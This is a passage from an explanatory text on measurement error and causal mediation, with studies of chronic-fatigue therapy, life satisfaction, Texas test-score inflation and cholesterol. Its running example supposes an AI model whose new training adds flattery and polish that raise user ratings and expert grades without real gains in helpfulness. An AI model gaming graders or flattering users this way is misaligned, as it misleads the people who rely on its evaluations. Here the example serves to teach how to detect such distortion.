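A score can work if it accounts for the training version, as in the regression calibration described earlier, but the company has to fit a measurement model to calculate it. *LaMe* (2026), which develops a joint model for mediation with many variables, notes that most multi-step methods do not use all the available data to build their scores.

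*Measurement Induced Confounding* (Perrett and Kanopka, 2026) tests score substitution in a closely related problem. Suppose more motivated people are more likely to go to college and also earn more. To estimate the effect of college on income, a researcher has to hold motivation fixed, just as the company has to hold helpfulness fixed to estimate the direct effect of its training. Perrett and Kanopka simulated 1,000 people who answered 100 yes-or-no questions about motivation. Adjusting for the number of "yes" answers biased the estimated effect of college by about 0.05 standard deviations. The bias was 0.06 with scores from item response theory, which gives more weight to more informative questions, and 0.05 when adjusting for all 100 answers separately. A model that estimated motivation, college attendance and income jointly was unbiased, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect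 95% of the time.

Perrett and Kanopka also used data from an experiment that asked people whether they would prefer a mathematics or a vocabulary lesson, then randomly assigned them to one. Keeping only the people who got their preferred lesson gives data that resemble an observational study, and the full experiment provides the effect to compare against. In the full experiment, the mathematics lesson raised scores on a later test by 0.76 points. On the reduced data, regressions that adjusted for earlier mathematics ability with either kind of score gave 1.24, and joint estimation gave 0.73. This is a single data set, so joint estimation may have come this close partly by luck. It also depends on the equations having the right form, which Perrett and Kanopka name as its main weakness.

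*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) also treats joint estimation as the benchmark where it is feasible, but notes that ignoring measurement error may be reasonable when the error is small relative to the variation in the construct. The company could judge this from the reliability of its score. With a reliability of 0.98, the spurious direct effect in the example would be only 0.04.

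### Fear avoidance in a trial of therapy for chronic fatigue

Goldsmith, Chalder and colleagues (2016), in *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding*, applied a latent-variable model to PACE, a randomised trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome. Using data on about 320 people, they compared cognitive behavioural therapy with adaptive pacing therapy, which advised patients to balance activity and rest. The trial had found that cognitive behavioural therapy led to better physical functioning. They asked how much of this difference came from a reduction in fear avoidance, roughly the belief that activity is harmful and should be avoided.

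They had only one questionnaire for fear avoidance and one for physical functioning, but patients completed both at the start and after 12, 24 and 52 weeks. Repeated measurements can reveal noise in much the same way as different measures can. Suppose a patient's true fear at 52 weeks depends on true fear at 12 weeks only through its level at 24 weeks. Without measurement error, the correlation between the first and last of these scores would equal the product of the two correlations between neighbouring visits. If the neighbouring correlations are 0.72 and 0.64, the product is 0.46. A correlation of 0.576 between the first and last scores would be too high, and noise in the middle score would explain it. The reliability of that score is 0.72 × 0.64 / 0.576 = 0.8. (These correlations are invented.)

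Goldsmith and colleagues compared a model that took the scores at face value with one that separated true scores from noise. They assumed that the noise in each questionnaire had the same variance at every visit. The second model fitted better, which is evidence that the noise mattered, but correcting for it changed the estimates in two different ways:

- When the model let fear avoidance at one visit affect functioning at the next, allowing for error made the estimated effect larger, as the formulas for a noisy mediator predict.
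- When the model let fear avoidance affect functioning at the same visit, allowing for error made the estimated effect smaller.

The second result probably arises because the model also adjusts for functioning at the previous visit, which is another noisy score. If the analyst ignores that noise, the adjustment is incomplete, and some of the persistence in patients' functioning looks like an effect of their current fear. Correcting both questionnaires at once can therefore move the estimate in either direction.

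The same-visit version fit the data better. The fit improved further when the model allowed the errors in the two questionnaires to be correlated at each visit, as they would be if a bad day made a patient's answers to both more negative. In the best-fitting model, cognitive behavioural therapy raised functioning at 52 weeks by 0.69 standard deviations relative to pacing (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.95). The effect through fear avoidance was 0.28 standard deviations (0.15 to 0.44), or about 41% of the total.

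The model also assumed that a change in fear had the same effect on functioning at every visit. The data were consistent with this assumption, which reduced the standard error of the estimated effect from 0.057 to 0.030. In simulations based on the trial, ignoring measurement error biased most of the estimates. Larger samples generally didn't remove the bias, and where it persisted, they made the confidence intervals less likely to contain the true value.

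The 41% is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. If fear and functioning both changed by the same visit, the change in functioning may have reduced the fear. The first follow-up came after about seven therapy sessions, which may have been too late to see which changed first. Patients also knew which therapy they were receiving, and cognitive behavioural therapy deals directly with thoughts like those in the fear questionnaire, so some may have learned to answer differently without becoming less afraid. Allowing measurement errors to be correlated within a visit accounts for bad days, but not for this differential error or for a lasting influence on both true fear and true functioning.

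### Two measures without the straight lines

*Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* (Ghassami, Yang and colleagues, 2021) shows how to estimate direct and indirect effects without assuming that any relationship is linear. The method requires two measures of the hidden mediator, Z and W, which must meet different conditions.

- Among equally helpful answers from the same version, Z must be unrelated to the rating. The training may affect Z directly.
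- Among equally helpful answers, W must be unrelated to both the version and Z. But W may affect the rating directly.

In the running example, Z could be the experts' verdict and W could be the task record. The experts could then be more lenient towards the new version without biasing the result, as long as helpfulness is the only link between the training and the task record.

Take the earlier yes-or-no example, in which the old version solves 50% of users' problems and the new one 70%, and users give 2 more points to an answer that solves their problem. Under the new version, let the average rating be 4 for solved problems and 2 for unsolved ones. The company doesn't know any of this. It sees only the following averages for new answers:

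| New answers that experts | Average rating | Share recorded as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 3.8 | 70% |
| Failed | 2.6 | 40% |

It now looks for two numbers, one to assign to every recorded success and one to every recorded failure, that reproduce the average ratings in both rows:

0.7 × (success) + 0.3 × (failure) = 3.8

0.4 × (success) + 0.6 × (failure) = 2.6

The solution is 5 for a success and 1 for a failure. Ghassami and colleagues call this assignment a bridge function, because it converts the task record into ratings. The record shows success for 50% of the old answers, so the company applies the same numbers to them and gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. The new version would have received this average rating if its answers had been only as helpful as the old ones. Its actual average is 3.4, so the indirect effect is 3.4 − 3 = 0.4, which is correct. If the old version's actual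 average was 2.8, the direct effect is 3 − 2.8 = 0.2.

This calculation doesn't use the experts' verdicts on old answers, so it doesn't matter whether they judge the two versions by the same standard. It also measures the indirect effect under the new training. If helpfulness matters more to users under the new version, the indirect effect includes the extra term from the first section.

The method also requires completeness, which means that every difference in helpfulness that could matter must show up in the experts' verdicts. If experts passed solved and unsolved problems equally often, the two equations would be identical and the company couldn't solve them. The same difficulty arises if helpfulness has three levels and experts can only pass or fail an answer, because two verdicts can't distinguish three levels. For variables with a limited number of values, *Proximal Mediation Analysis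 with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) states the requirement as each measure having at least as many dimensions as the hidden variable. The company can't check this from its data because it would need to know how many levels of helpfulness there are.

Ghassami and colleagues extend the approach to non-randomised actions. If users chose their own version, satisfied people might both pick the new one and give higher ratings. The company could still estimate the total effect if all of it ran through helpfulness and nothing confounded helpfulness with either the choice of version or the rating. If part of the effect bypassed helpfulness, the company could estimate a different kind of indirect effect, which compares the ratings people actually gave with those they would have given if their answers had been only as helpful as the old version's.

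All of these results assume that helpfulness and ratings have no hidden common cause. Estimation also requires a lot of data. In simulations with a single hidden mediator and one background variable, 95% intervals for the key average (the 3 in the example) were 0.29 wide with 4,000 cases and 0.19 wide with 8,000. In a second simulation, with a two-part mediator and five background variables, the intervals were 2.40 and 1.37 wide.

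Wu and colleagues deal with a common cause that the action changes, such as the length of an answer in the first section. Adjusting for length would remove the part of the effect that runs from training through length to helpfulness. They therefore estimate only the effect that runs directly from the action to the mediator and then to the outcome. Their method allows the common cause to be hidden if two suitable measures of it exist, but it assumes that the mediator is observed. The company could therefore use the method for a hidden quality such as polish only if it could measure helpfulness directly.

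### Bounds from a single measure

If only one suitable measure is available, the company may still be able to narrow the range of possible effects. The method in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) requires a measure like the task record, whose errors don't depend on the action. It also assumes that a bridge function exists and is never negative, but it doesn't require finding that function or assuming completeness.

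In the example, 60% of new answers and 50% of old ones are recorded as successes. Moving from the new answers to the old ones multiplies the share of successes by 50/60, or 0.83, and the share of failures by 50/40, or 1.25. For any non-negative numbers the bridge function assigns to successes and failures, their average therefore changes by a factor between 0.83 and 1.25. The new version's average rating is 3.4, so it would have been between 2.83 and 4.25 if the answers had been only as helpful as the old ones, a range that includes the true value of 3. The indirect effect is therefore between −0.85 and 0.57, and the direct effect is between 0.03 and 1.45. The company can conclude that some of the total effect of 0.6 bypassed helpfulness, but not that helpfulness contributed anything.

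If the bridge function has to take negative values, the calculated range can miss the true value. In the example, 75% of solved problems and 25% of unsolved ones are recorded as successes. Suppose the record were less accurate, and these figures were 60% and 40%. To reproduce average ratings of 4 and 2, the bridge function would have to assign 8 to a success and −2 to a failure, which violates the requirement that it can't be negative. 54% of new answers and 50% of old ones would now be recorded as successes, and the same calculation would give a range of 3.15 to 3.70. This range is narrower than before but doesn't contain the true value of 3. A company that didn't know how noisy its record was could easily mistake the narrower range for a more informative result.

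### Hundreds of noisy measures

The problem with scores shrinks as the number of measures grows. If the company had 10 measures as good as the expert grade, with unrelated errors, their average would have a reliability of 0.94. With 100, it would be 0.993, and the estimated indirect effect in the worked example would be 1.99 instead of 2. Perrett and Kanopka's 100 questions did less well partly because a yes-or-no answer contains much less information than a grade.

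Yadav, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with High-Dimensional Surrogates*, build a method on this idea. It takes the action, the outcome and a large number of noisy measures of the mediator, and can also use noisy measures of background variables. It estimates the direct and indirect effects with confidence intervals, in three stages:

1. It splits the cases into two halves. In one half, it finds the few weighted combinations of the measures that account for most of their shared variation.
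2. In the other half, it calculates these combinations for each case and uses them as the mediator in ordinary regressions, which can have different slopes with and without the action.
3. It swaps the halves, repeats the process and averages the results.

The analyst doesn't have to know the number of hidden factors. In simulations with three true factors, using seven worked well, but using too few could cause lasting bias. The 95% intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time across simulated samples of 500 to 2,500 cases with 500 to 5,000 measures.

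Unlike the two previous methods, this one keeps the linear equations. It also needs very many measures. Adding measures reduces the bias from noise, but in a large enough sample even a small remaining bias exceeds the sampling error. Yadav and colleagues' proof requires the number of measures to grow faster than the number of cases, although they think a weaker condition may be enough.

The measures' errors must also be independent of the action and mostly unrelated to one another. A company could easily produce 1,000 automated checks of each answer by asking one language model 1,000 questions about it. If that model favored polished answers, all the checks would share this bias, and the method would treat it as one of the hidden factors.

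Yadav and colleagues applied the method to data from 649 people in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease. They asked whether depressive symptoms worsen cognition through oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells that is hard to measure directly. Their measures of it were DNA methylation levels at 3,206 sites that earlier studies had linked to Alzheimer's. Methylation is a chemical marking of DNA that oxidative stress can alter. People with more depressive symptoms scored 3.62 points worse on a cognitive test (95% interval 1.68 to 6.19). The estimated indirect effect through oxidative stress was 0.04 points (−0.51 to 0.49).

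This is little evidence of mediation, but it doesn't rule out a role for oxidative stress. The factors that account for most of the variation in methylation may reflect something else, such as age or the mix of cells in a blood sample. Depression also wasn't randomised, and early dementia may cause depressive symptoms, just as depression may cause dementia.

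## Testing whether one goal carries the action's effect on every indicator

The company didn't use the rise in the average task record under the new training when it estimated the effect through helpfulness from its three indicators, but it can predict that rise. The record has half the grade's loading, so if the training works only through helpfulness, the average record should rise by half as much as the average grade. A different rise would suggest that the training affects the record, the grade or both in some way other than through helpfulness.

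VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2022), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, turned this idea into a general test. The company can use the test to tell which of the two worlds it is in, provided it knows something about its task record.

### A factor model can fit when the action bypasses the construct

Researchers often check that a single factor accounts for the correlations among their indicators, then treat that factor as a cause or an effect in later studies. World two, where the new training adds polish but no helpfulness, shows why this is risky. Suppose polish doesn't affect the task record there, so M2 = 0.5G + e2 as before.

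Among answers from the same version, A is constant, so each indicator is a multiple of helpfulness plus an unrelated error. A one-factor model therefore fits perfectly, as it does in world one. But the factor model describes only how the indicators vary together within a version, not how the training changes them.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt's test checks the structural model mentioned earlier, in which other variables are related to the indicators only through the construct. This condition holds in world one but not in world two.

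Good fit is not even strong evidence that there is only one construct. *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* (VanderWeele) gives the example of anxiety and depression. If they are separate conditions that worsen each other, they will come to rise and fall together, and a questionnaire given once may suggest a single factor. Factor analyses of anxiety and depression questions do suggest one factor, although there is considerable evidence that each condition leads to the other.

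### Why the scaled effects must agree

Write X for any of the indicators and λ for its loading, so that

X = λG + error

If the training affects X only through helpfulness, the error has the same average under both versions. Then

average X under the new training = λ × (average G under the new training) + average error

average X under the old training = λ × (average G under the old training) + average error

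Subtracting the second line from the first removes the error and leaves

effect on X = λa

Dividing the action's effect on any indicator by that indicator's loading gives a, the action's effect on helpfulness. The company can therefore check whether the results agree across indicators without observing G.

The argument doesn't require the errors to be normal or unrelated to one another. It also works for variables other than the training. For any variable Z, any two of its values and any two indicators i and j, a structural model implies

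λi × (difference in average Xj) = λj × (difference in average Xi)

Z could be a later outcome, such as whether the user renews a subscription. If the model is structural, the differences in average grade, record and rating between users who renew and users who don't should be in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 2. This holds even if a confounder, such as the user's occupation, affects both helpfulness and renewal, because occupation would still be related to the indicators only through helpfulness. Researchers can therefore run the test on observational data without adjusting for such confounders.

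VanderWeele and Vansteelandt extend the result to several constructs. If accuracy and tone both affected the three indicators, the training's effects on the two constructs would have to account for its effects on all three indicators. Two effects can't produce every possible combination of three, so the data could still contradict the model. In general, the test requires more indicators than constructs.

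### Testing with and without the loadings

Sample averages almost never match exactly, so the company needs to know how much they could differ by chance. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt offer two tests, only one of which uses the loadings.

The test with loadings needs at least three indicators. It estimates the loadings from the covariances, much as the company did earlier. It then looks for the averages that come closest to the observed ones while keeping the differences between groups proportional to the loadings. The test statistic measures the remaining gap relative to sampling error, including the error in the estimated loadings. If the model is structural, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with

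(number of indicators − 1) × (number of groups − 1)

degrees of freedom. The company has three indicators and two versions, which gives two degrees of freedom. One number, a, has to explain three effects, so the effects can depart from the model in two independent ways.

The test assumes that the indicators' errors are unrelated when it estimates the loadings. Suppose that in world one experts and users share a taste for long answers, which adds 0.5 to the covariance between grades and ratings. The estimated loadings are then about 1.12 for the grade, 0.45 for the record and 2.24 for the rating, instead of 1, 0.5 and 2. The scaled effects are about 0.89, 1.12 and 0.89. With enough data the company would reject the structural model, even though the training works only through helpfulness.

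The training can distort the loadings too. If the company pooled equal numbers of old and new answers in world two, the polish in the new answers would add the same 0.5 to that covariance and produce the same wrong loadings. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt warn that a treatment that affects only some indicators can change the factor structure as more people receive it.

The test without loadings avoids this problem, and two indicators are enough. But it needs at least three groups, such as three versions of the assistant. Suppose that, compared with the old version, version B raises the average grade by 1 point and the average record by 0.5. If version C raises the grade by 0.4, it should raise the record by 0.2. We don't have to know the loadings to make this prediction, because the ratio between the two changes should be the same for every version. The degrees of freedom are

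(number of indicators − 1) × (number of groups − 2)

which is zero when there are only two versions.

A test that ignores the loadings can miss effects that bypass the goal. Suppose versions B and C both leave helpfulness unchanged, and C adds 0.4 times as much polish as B. Version B raises grades by 1 and ratings by 2, version C raises them by 0.4 and 0.8, and neither changes the record. These changes are proportional, so the structural model passes the test. The loadings would show the problem, because a record with a loading of 0.5 should have risen along with the grades.

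### Life satisfaction and mortality

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied both tests to the Satisfaction with Life Scale, one of the most widely used measures of well-being. People rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agree with each of five statements, and researchers add up the ratings. The scale is good by the usual standards, and a single factor explains much of the variation in the ratings.

The data came from the Health and Retirement Study, and participants in this analysis were 66 years old on average. Kim and colleagues had already related 12,998 participants' scores to deaths over the next four years, adjusting for many background variables. People in the top third of scores were 0.74 times as likely to die as people in the bottom third (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.87). But when they analysed the five statements separately, one stood out.

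| Statement, paraphrased | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| My life is mostly close to my ideal | 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| My living conditions are excellent | 0.79 | 0.66 to 0.95 |
| I am satisfied with my life | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.84 |
| I have got the important things I want so far | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.99 |
| I would change almost nothing if I lived again | 0.98 | 0.83 to 1.16 |

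The test with loadings compared the average answers of people who later died with those of people who survived, using 12,135 complete records. The statistic was 57.25 with 4 degrees of freedom. If the structural model were right, the statistic would exceed 9.5 about 5% of the time and reach 57.25 about once in 90 billion tests.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt needed more groups to run the test without loadings, so they divided both the survivors and the people who died by whether they had exercised at least once a week some years earlier. With 10,362 complete records, the statistic was 141.73 with 8 degrees of freedom, again far larger than chance would produce. The four groups differ in exercise as well as survival, so this result doesn't isolate the relation with mortality, but it is still evidence against the structural model, which has to hold for exercise too.

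The tests are strong evidence that no single life satisfaction variable underlies all five answers and explains their relation to death. They don't identify the true structure. The attitudes behind the individual answers might have separate effects on health, there might be several constructs, or the answers might be related to death without affecting it.

Despite these results, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt consider the scale a useful summary of how people regard their lives. They think that whether the summary should include a lack of regret is a conceptual question. Without the fifth statement, the other four might fit the structural model for mortality but still not fit it for a different outcome. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt recommend analysing indicators one at a time until tests with many treatments and outcomes have failed to reject the model. Even then, the tests would support the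 model but not prove it.

An indicator with a limited range can also cause a rejection. In one of VanderWeele's simulations, a single construct produced six indicators, but three could not register its low values and the other three could not register its high values. A one-factor model fitted the 1,000 simulated cases extremely badly, while a two-factor model fitted well. The company could have a similar problem if nearly all tasks already succeeded under the old version, because the record would have little room to rise. A real gain in helpfulness would then move the record less than its loading predicts.

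### Back to the two worlds

The company could not tell the two worlds apart from the grade and the rating alone, however many answers it collected. Adding the task record makes it possible to distinguish them.

| Indicator | Loading | Effect in world one | Scaled effect | Effect in world two | Scaled effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grade (M1) | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Task record (M2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
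| User rating (P) | 2 | 2.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |

In world one, all three scaled effects equal 1, which is the true effect on helpfulness. In world two they disagree.

A discrepancy this large takes few answers to detect. Suppose the company knows the loadings, and the noise in the record has a variance of 1/6. If it compared only the grade and the record, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the discrepancy with about 20 answers per version. If polish added only 0.1 points to the grades, the company would need about 2,100 answers per version for the same chance. Agreement in a small trial is therefore weak evidence that the grades are unbiased.

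Rejection alone doesn't show which indicator is at fault, even when most of them agree. In world two, the scaled effects on the grade and the rating both equal 1, but they agree only because polish happens to affect the grade and the rating in the same ratio as helpfulness does. The data would look the same if the new training had raised helpfulness by 1 and a fault in the new software had kept half a point of improvement out of the task record.

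The company can work out the training's effect on helpfulness if it knows that the training can affect the task record only through helpfulness. The record didn't rise, so the training had no effect on helpfulness. The 1-point rise in grades is then all grading error, and the 2-point rise in ratings is all direct effect. This is correct for world two, and the same reasoning gives an indirect effect of 2 in world one.

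The rating needs separate treatment because the company already suspects that the training affects it directly. Suppose flattery adds 1 point to the ratings in world one. The scaled effects become 1, 1 and 1.5, so the structural model fails. The grade and the record still agree, and there is no sign of a problem with the measures. Multiplying the extra 0.5 by the rating's loading of 2 gives the direct effect of 1.

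Confounding between helpfulness and ratings would still bias this calculation, because it changes the rating's estimated loading. The theorem allows for confounding with an outside variable such as renewals, but not with an indicator.

### When every indicator moves in proportion

Now consider a third world. As in world two, the new training adds polish and leaves helpfulness unchanged. But this time the company fills in the task record by asking users whether they succeeded, and polished answers make people more likely to think so. The record gains 0.5 points:

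M2 = 0.5G + 0.5A + e2

The effects on the three indicators are 1, 0.5 and 2, as in world one, and all the scaled effects equal 1. The company would conclude that the training had raised helpfulness by 1, although the training had no effect on helpfulness. More generally, if the training raises helpfulness by a and also adds k times each indicator's loading to that indicator, every scaled effect equals a + k. The company could not tell how much of that sum was k, however many answers it collected.

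If the training affected each indicator through a separate path, such exact proportions would be a coincidence. But they could plausibly arise if experts and users all respond to a general impression of the answer, which depends on both its helpfulness and its polish. The three indicators then measure this impression, and anything that improves it moves them in proportion to their loadings. In this case the structural model is correct, but its construct is the impression rather than helpfulness.

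When the scaled effects agree, one variable could be carrying the training's effect on all the indicators. To show that this variable is helpfulness, researchers need the kind of evidence Cronbach and Meehl described, or an indicator that impressions can't influence, such as an automatic check of whether the assistant's code runs correctly.

### Scores on high-stakes and low-stakes school tests

Education officials have compared indicators in roughly this way for decades. A test is high-stakes when rewards or penalties depend on the scores. According to Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*, for example, Chicago required pupils in three grades to reach a minimum score in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. Pupils who fell short had to attend six weeks of summer school.

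Test-based accountability policies aim to increase learning, but they also encourage schools to raise scores in other ways. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook, describes work by Koretz and Hamilton showing that validity evidence from low-stakes conditions is not enough to support using a test for accountability. The company has the same problem because its evidence that ratings track helpfulness well comes from before anyone trained the assistant to raise them.

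A low-stakes test of the same subject provides a check. When scores are measured in standard deviations, a test's loading is the correlation between its scores and the construct, which should be similar for two well-made tests of the same ability. If only learning changes, scores on the two tests should therefore rise by similar amounts.

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) reported that scores in Texas rose much more on the state's own test, the TAAS, than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). TAAS results affected pupils' graduation and teachers' evaluations, while NAEP tests samples of pupils and has no consequences for them. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for students of colour. On the TAAS, the gains for different groups ranged from 0.31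 to 0.49. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose by 0.25 to 0.43, more than reading scores did, but the TAAS gains were again much larger. The mathematics comparison is less exact because the NAEP figures cover 1992 to 1996 and the TAAS figures 1994 to 1998.

Different loadings are an unlikely explanation. The discrepancy in reading was smallest for white pupils, who gained 0.31 on the TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. If a single ability accounted for both gains, NAEP's loading could be at most 0.13 / 0.31 = 0.42, and less than a fifth of the variance in NAEP reading scores would come from that ability. That would be surprising for a test that Klein and colleagues considered the best benchmark available.

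The structural model also has to hold for differences between groups of pupils. By 1998, the gap between white and Black pupils' average scores was about half as large on the TAAS as on NAEP. Over four years, the gap had narrowed substantially on the TAAS and widened slightly on NAEP. Some of this may be a ceiling effect, because white pupils' TAAS scores could not rise much further if many of them were already getting nearly every question right. But a ceiling would also have held down the TAAS gains, so it can't explain why they were so large.

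Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the pupils took the TAAS. The table shows some of the correlations, first between individual pupils' scores and then between school averages.

| Tests compared | Pupils | School averages |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice science and hands-on science | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Multiple-choice science and open-ended mathematics | 0.55 | 0.78 |
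| TAAS mathematics and open-ended mathematics | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| TAAS mathematics and TAAS reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Averaging usually strengthens correlations because individual errors tend to cancel. Correlations among the researchers' own tests did strengthen, but the correlation between the TAAS mathematics test and the open-ended one almost vanished. Schools with high TAAS averages in mathematics did no better than other schools on the open-ended test. Differences in how intensively schools prepared pupils for the TAAS could produce this pattern. But the schools were few and all from one part of the state, so Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them.

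A more innocent explanation is that the TAAS and NAEP covered different material. Texas designed the TAAS to measure its own curriculum, whereas NAEP follows a national consensus about what pupils should learn. Texas pupils might have learned much more of the Texas curriculum, only some of which was on NAEP. Klein and colleagues accepted that gains on the two tests need not match if the tests assessed different skills. They did not compare the content of the tests, though they doubted that reading and mathematics could be so different in Texas from the rest of the country. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because learning more of the Texas curriculum and practising TAAS-style questions would both make the gains on the two tests differ.

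Evidence about what happened in classrooms can help. White (1997) reported in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* that scores on KIRIS, Kentucky's high-stakes test, rose in every subject. For *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) asked teachers about the early gains in their own schools. The teachers gave much more credit to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Koretz and Barron later evaluated the gains in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information*, which Klein and colleagues cite as evidence that score inflation was not confined to Texas.

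The discrepancy between state tests and NAEP is widespread. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob found considerable score inflation in several states with quite different testing systems. The latest estimates are in *Two Watches* (2026), where reardon, Ho and Min compared two-year changes on state tests and NAEP between 2009 and 2024. State scores rose faster by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Earlier studies put the figure at 0.08, both for four states in the 1990s and for 26 states between 2003 and 2005. For white fourth-graders' reading in Texas, it was about 0.09 every two years.

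After allowing for random error in the trends, the same study estimated that the true changes on the two tests had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83. If both tests measured the same change in learning, the true changes would be equal in every state and the correlation would be 1. The lower estimate suggests that the tests measure partly different skills, which may explain some of the discrepancy. The faster average rise on state tests is consistent both with teaching to the test and with state tests matching more closely what schools teach.

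The state tests still help estimate changes on NAEP. NAEP's two-year trends are noisy, with a reliability of only 0.45, because it tests a sample of pupils. Reardon and colleagues show that an estimate based on a state's own test, corrected for that test's average bias, can sometimes be closer to the true change on NAEP than the observed NAEP trend is. The company could use expert grades that reward polish in a similar way if it had compared them with a trustworthy task record across many earlier training changes. It would then know how much the grades usually overstate an improvement, although a new change might add more polish than the earlier ones did.

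## When a high-level goal is a well-defined causal variable

If helpfulness is made up of accuracy, clarity and completeness, as in a formative model, its effect on ratings may depend on which of them improves. Total cholesterol is a well-known example of the same problem in medicine.

### Total cholesterol and heart disease

Total cholesterol is a macro-variable, meaning a high-level variable computed from lower-level ones, in this case the amounts of LDL, HDL and other kinds of cholesterol in the blood. LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, while HDL cholesterol helps to prevent it. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines ask what happens when researchers treat total cholesterol as a cause.

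Suppose that, in invented units,

risk = 2 × LDL − HDL

A diet that raises total cholesterol by 10 adds 20 to the risk if it raises only LDL, but subtracts 10 if it raises only HDL. The effect of raising total cholesterol by 10 therefore has no single value.

Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. In their example, each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if that one is LDL and 0.1 if it is HDL. A randomised trial of a drug that brings the total to medium would give a single figure for the risk of heart disease. It would not show that another drug with the same effect on the total could have the opposite effect on heart disease. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, report that diet experiments conflicted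 in this way, with some finding that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease and others that it increased the disease.

Total cholesterol becomes usable as a causal variable if we restrict the ways of changing it. Suppose that every permitted diet changes LDL and HDL in the ratio 4 to 1. A rise of 10 in the total then always consists of 8 units of LDL and 2 of HDL, and the effect on risk is always 16 − 2 = 14.

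Another way to remove the ambiguity is to specify which component changes when we set the total. *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) treats the total as tied by definition to its components. Setting the total to a new level contradicts the equations for the components unless we switch off at least one of them. If we switch off only the LDL equation, the instruction is unambiguous because LDL must make up the whole difference. In the example, that gives an effect of +20, while switching off only the HDL equation gives −10.

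A macro-variable can also be well defined for one outcome and not for another. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that the probability of heart disease is 0.3 whichever kind of cholesterol is high. Setting total cholesterol to medium then has a definite effect on heart disease, but it still has no definite effect on a second disease that depends only on HDL. Helpfulness might likewise have a definite effect on ratings but not on whether users renew their subscriptions.

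In the modified example, once we know the total, the separate LDL and HDL levels do not improve our prediction of heart disease. The company could check for the same pattern in its own data. If accuracy and clarity still predict ratings among answers with the same total helpfulness score, the total may leave out a difference that matters. This would be a warning sign but would not prove it, because confounding could produce the same result.

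### How an ambiguous goal creates a false direct effect

An ambiguous goal also distorts the split between direct and indirect effects. Suppose helpfulness is the sum of accuracy and clarity, and the company measures both perfectly. Users add 2 points to the rating for each unit of clarity but don't notice accuracy. Among answers from the same version, accuracy and clarity are independent and have equal variance, and there is no confounding.

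A regression of ratings on helpfulness then gives a slope of 1, because half of the variation in helpfulness comes from clarity, which raises ratings by 2 points per unit, and half comes from accuracy, which has no effect on ratings. The table shows what the company would conclude about three changes in training that each raise helpfulness by 1.

| What the new training improved | Effect on ratings | Estimated indirect effect | Estimated direct effect |
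|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity by 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy by 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Accuracy and clarity by 0.5 each | 1 | 1 | 0 |

None of the changes altered anything except accuracy and clarity, so the estimates in the first two rows are misleading. In the first row, half of the effect seems to bypass helpfulness, as it would if the company had added flattery. In the second, something about the new version seems to put users off. The estimate is sensible only in the third row, where the training raises accuracy and clarity in the same proportion as they contribute to the ordinary variation between answers.

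### What it takes for two causal models to agree

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed causal model and a coarse one that agree on the effects of permitted interventions. For example, a patient with an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 50 has a total cholesterol of 120 + 50 = 170 and a risk of 2 × 120 − 50 = 190.

- A state map turns every state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one. Here it adds LDL to HDL and keeps the risk, so the patient's state becomes a total of 170 and a risk of 190.
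- An intervention map turns every permitted intervention in the detailed model into one in the coarse model. "Set LDL to 128 and HDL to 52" becomes "set the total to 180".
- Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result must give the same answer as summarising first and then intervening in the coarse model.

The third part fails if the patient may follow any diet:

| Intervention in the detailed model | Total | Risk |
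|---|---|---|
| LDL to 130, HDL stays at 50 | 180 | 210 |
| LDL stays at 120, HDL to 60 | 180 | 180 |
| LDL to 128, HDL to 52 | 180 | 204 |

All three interventions become "set the total to 180", and the coarse model can give only one risk for that. If the only permitted diets are those with the 4-to-1 ratio, the equation

risk = 190 + 1.4 × (total − 170)

gives the right answer every time. For a total of 180 it gives 204.

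Rubenstein and colleagues call a coarse model that passes such a test an exact transformation of the detailed one. Their models include chance, so the two routes must lead to the same probability distribution, not just the same number. One of their two conditions on the intervention map is that every intervention in the coarse model must correspond to at least one in the detailed model, which ensures that somebody could carry it out.

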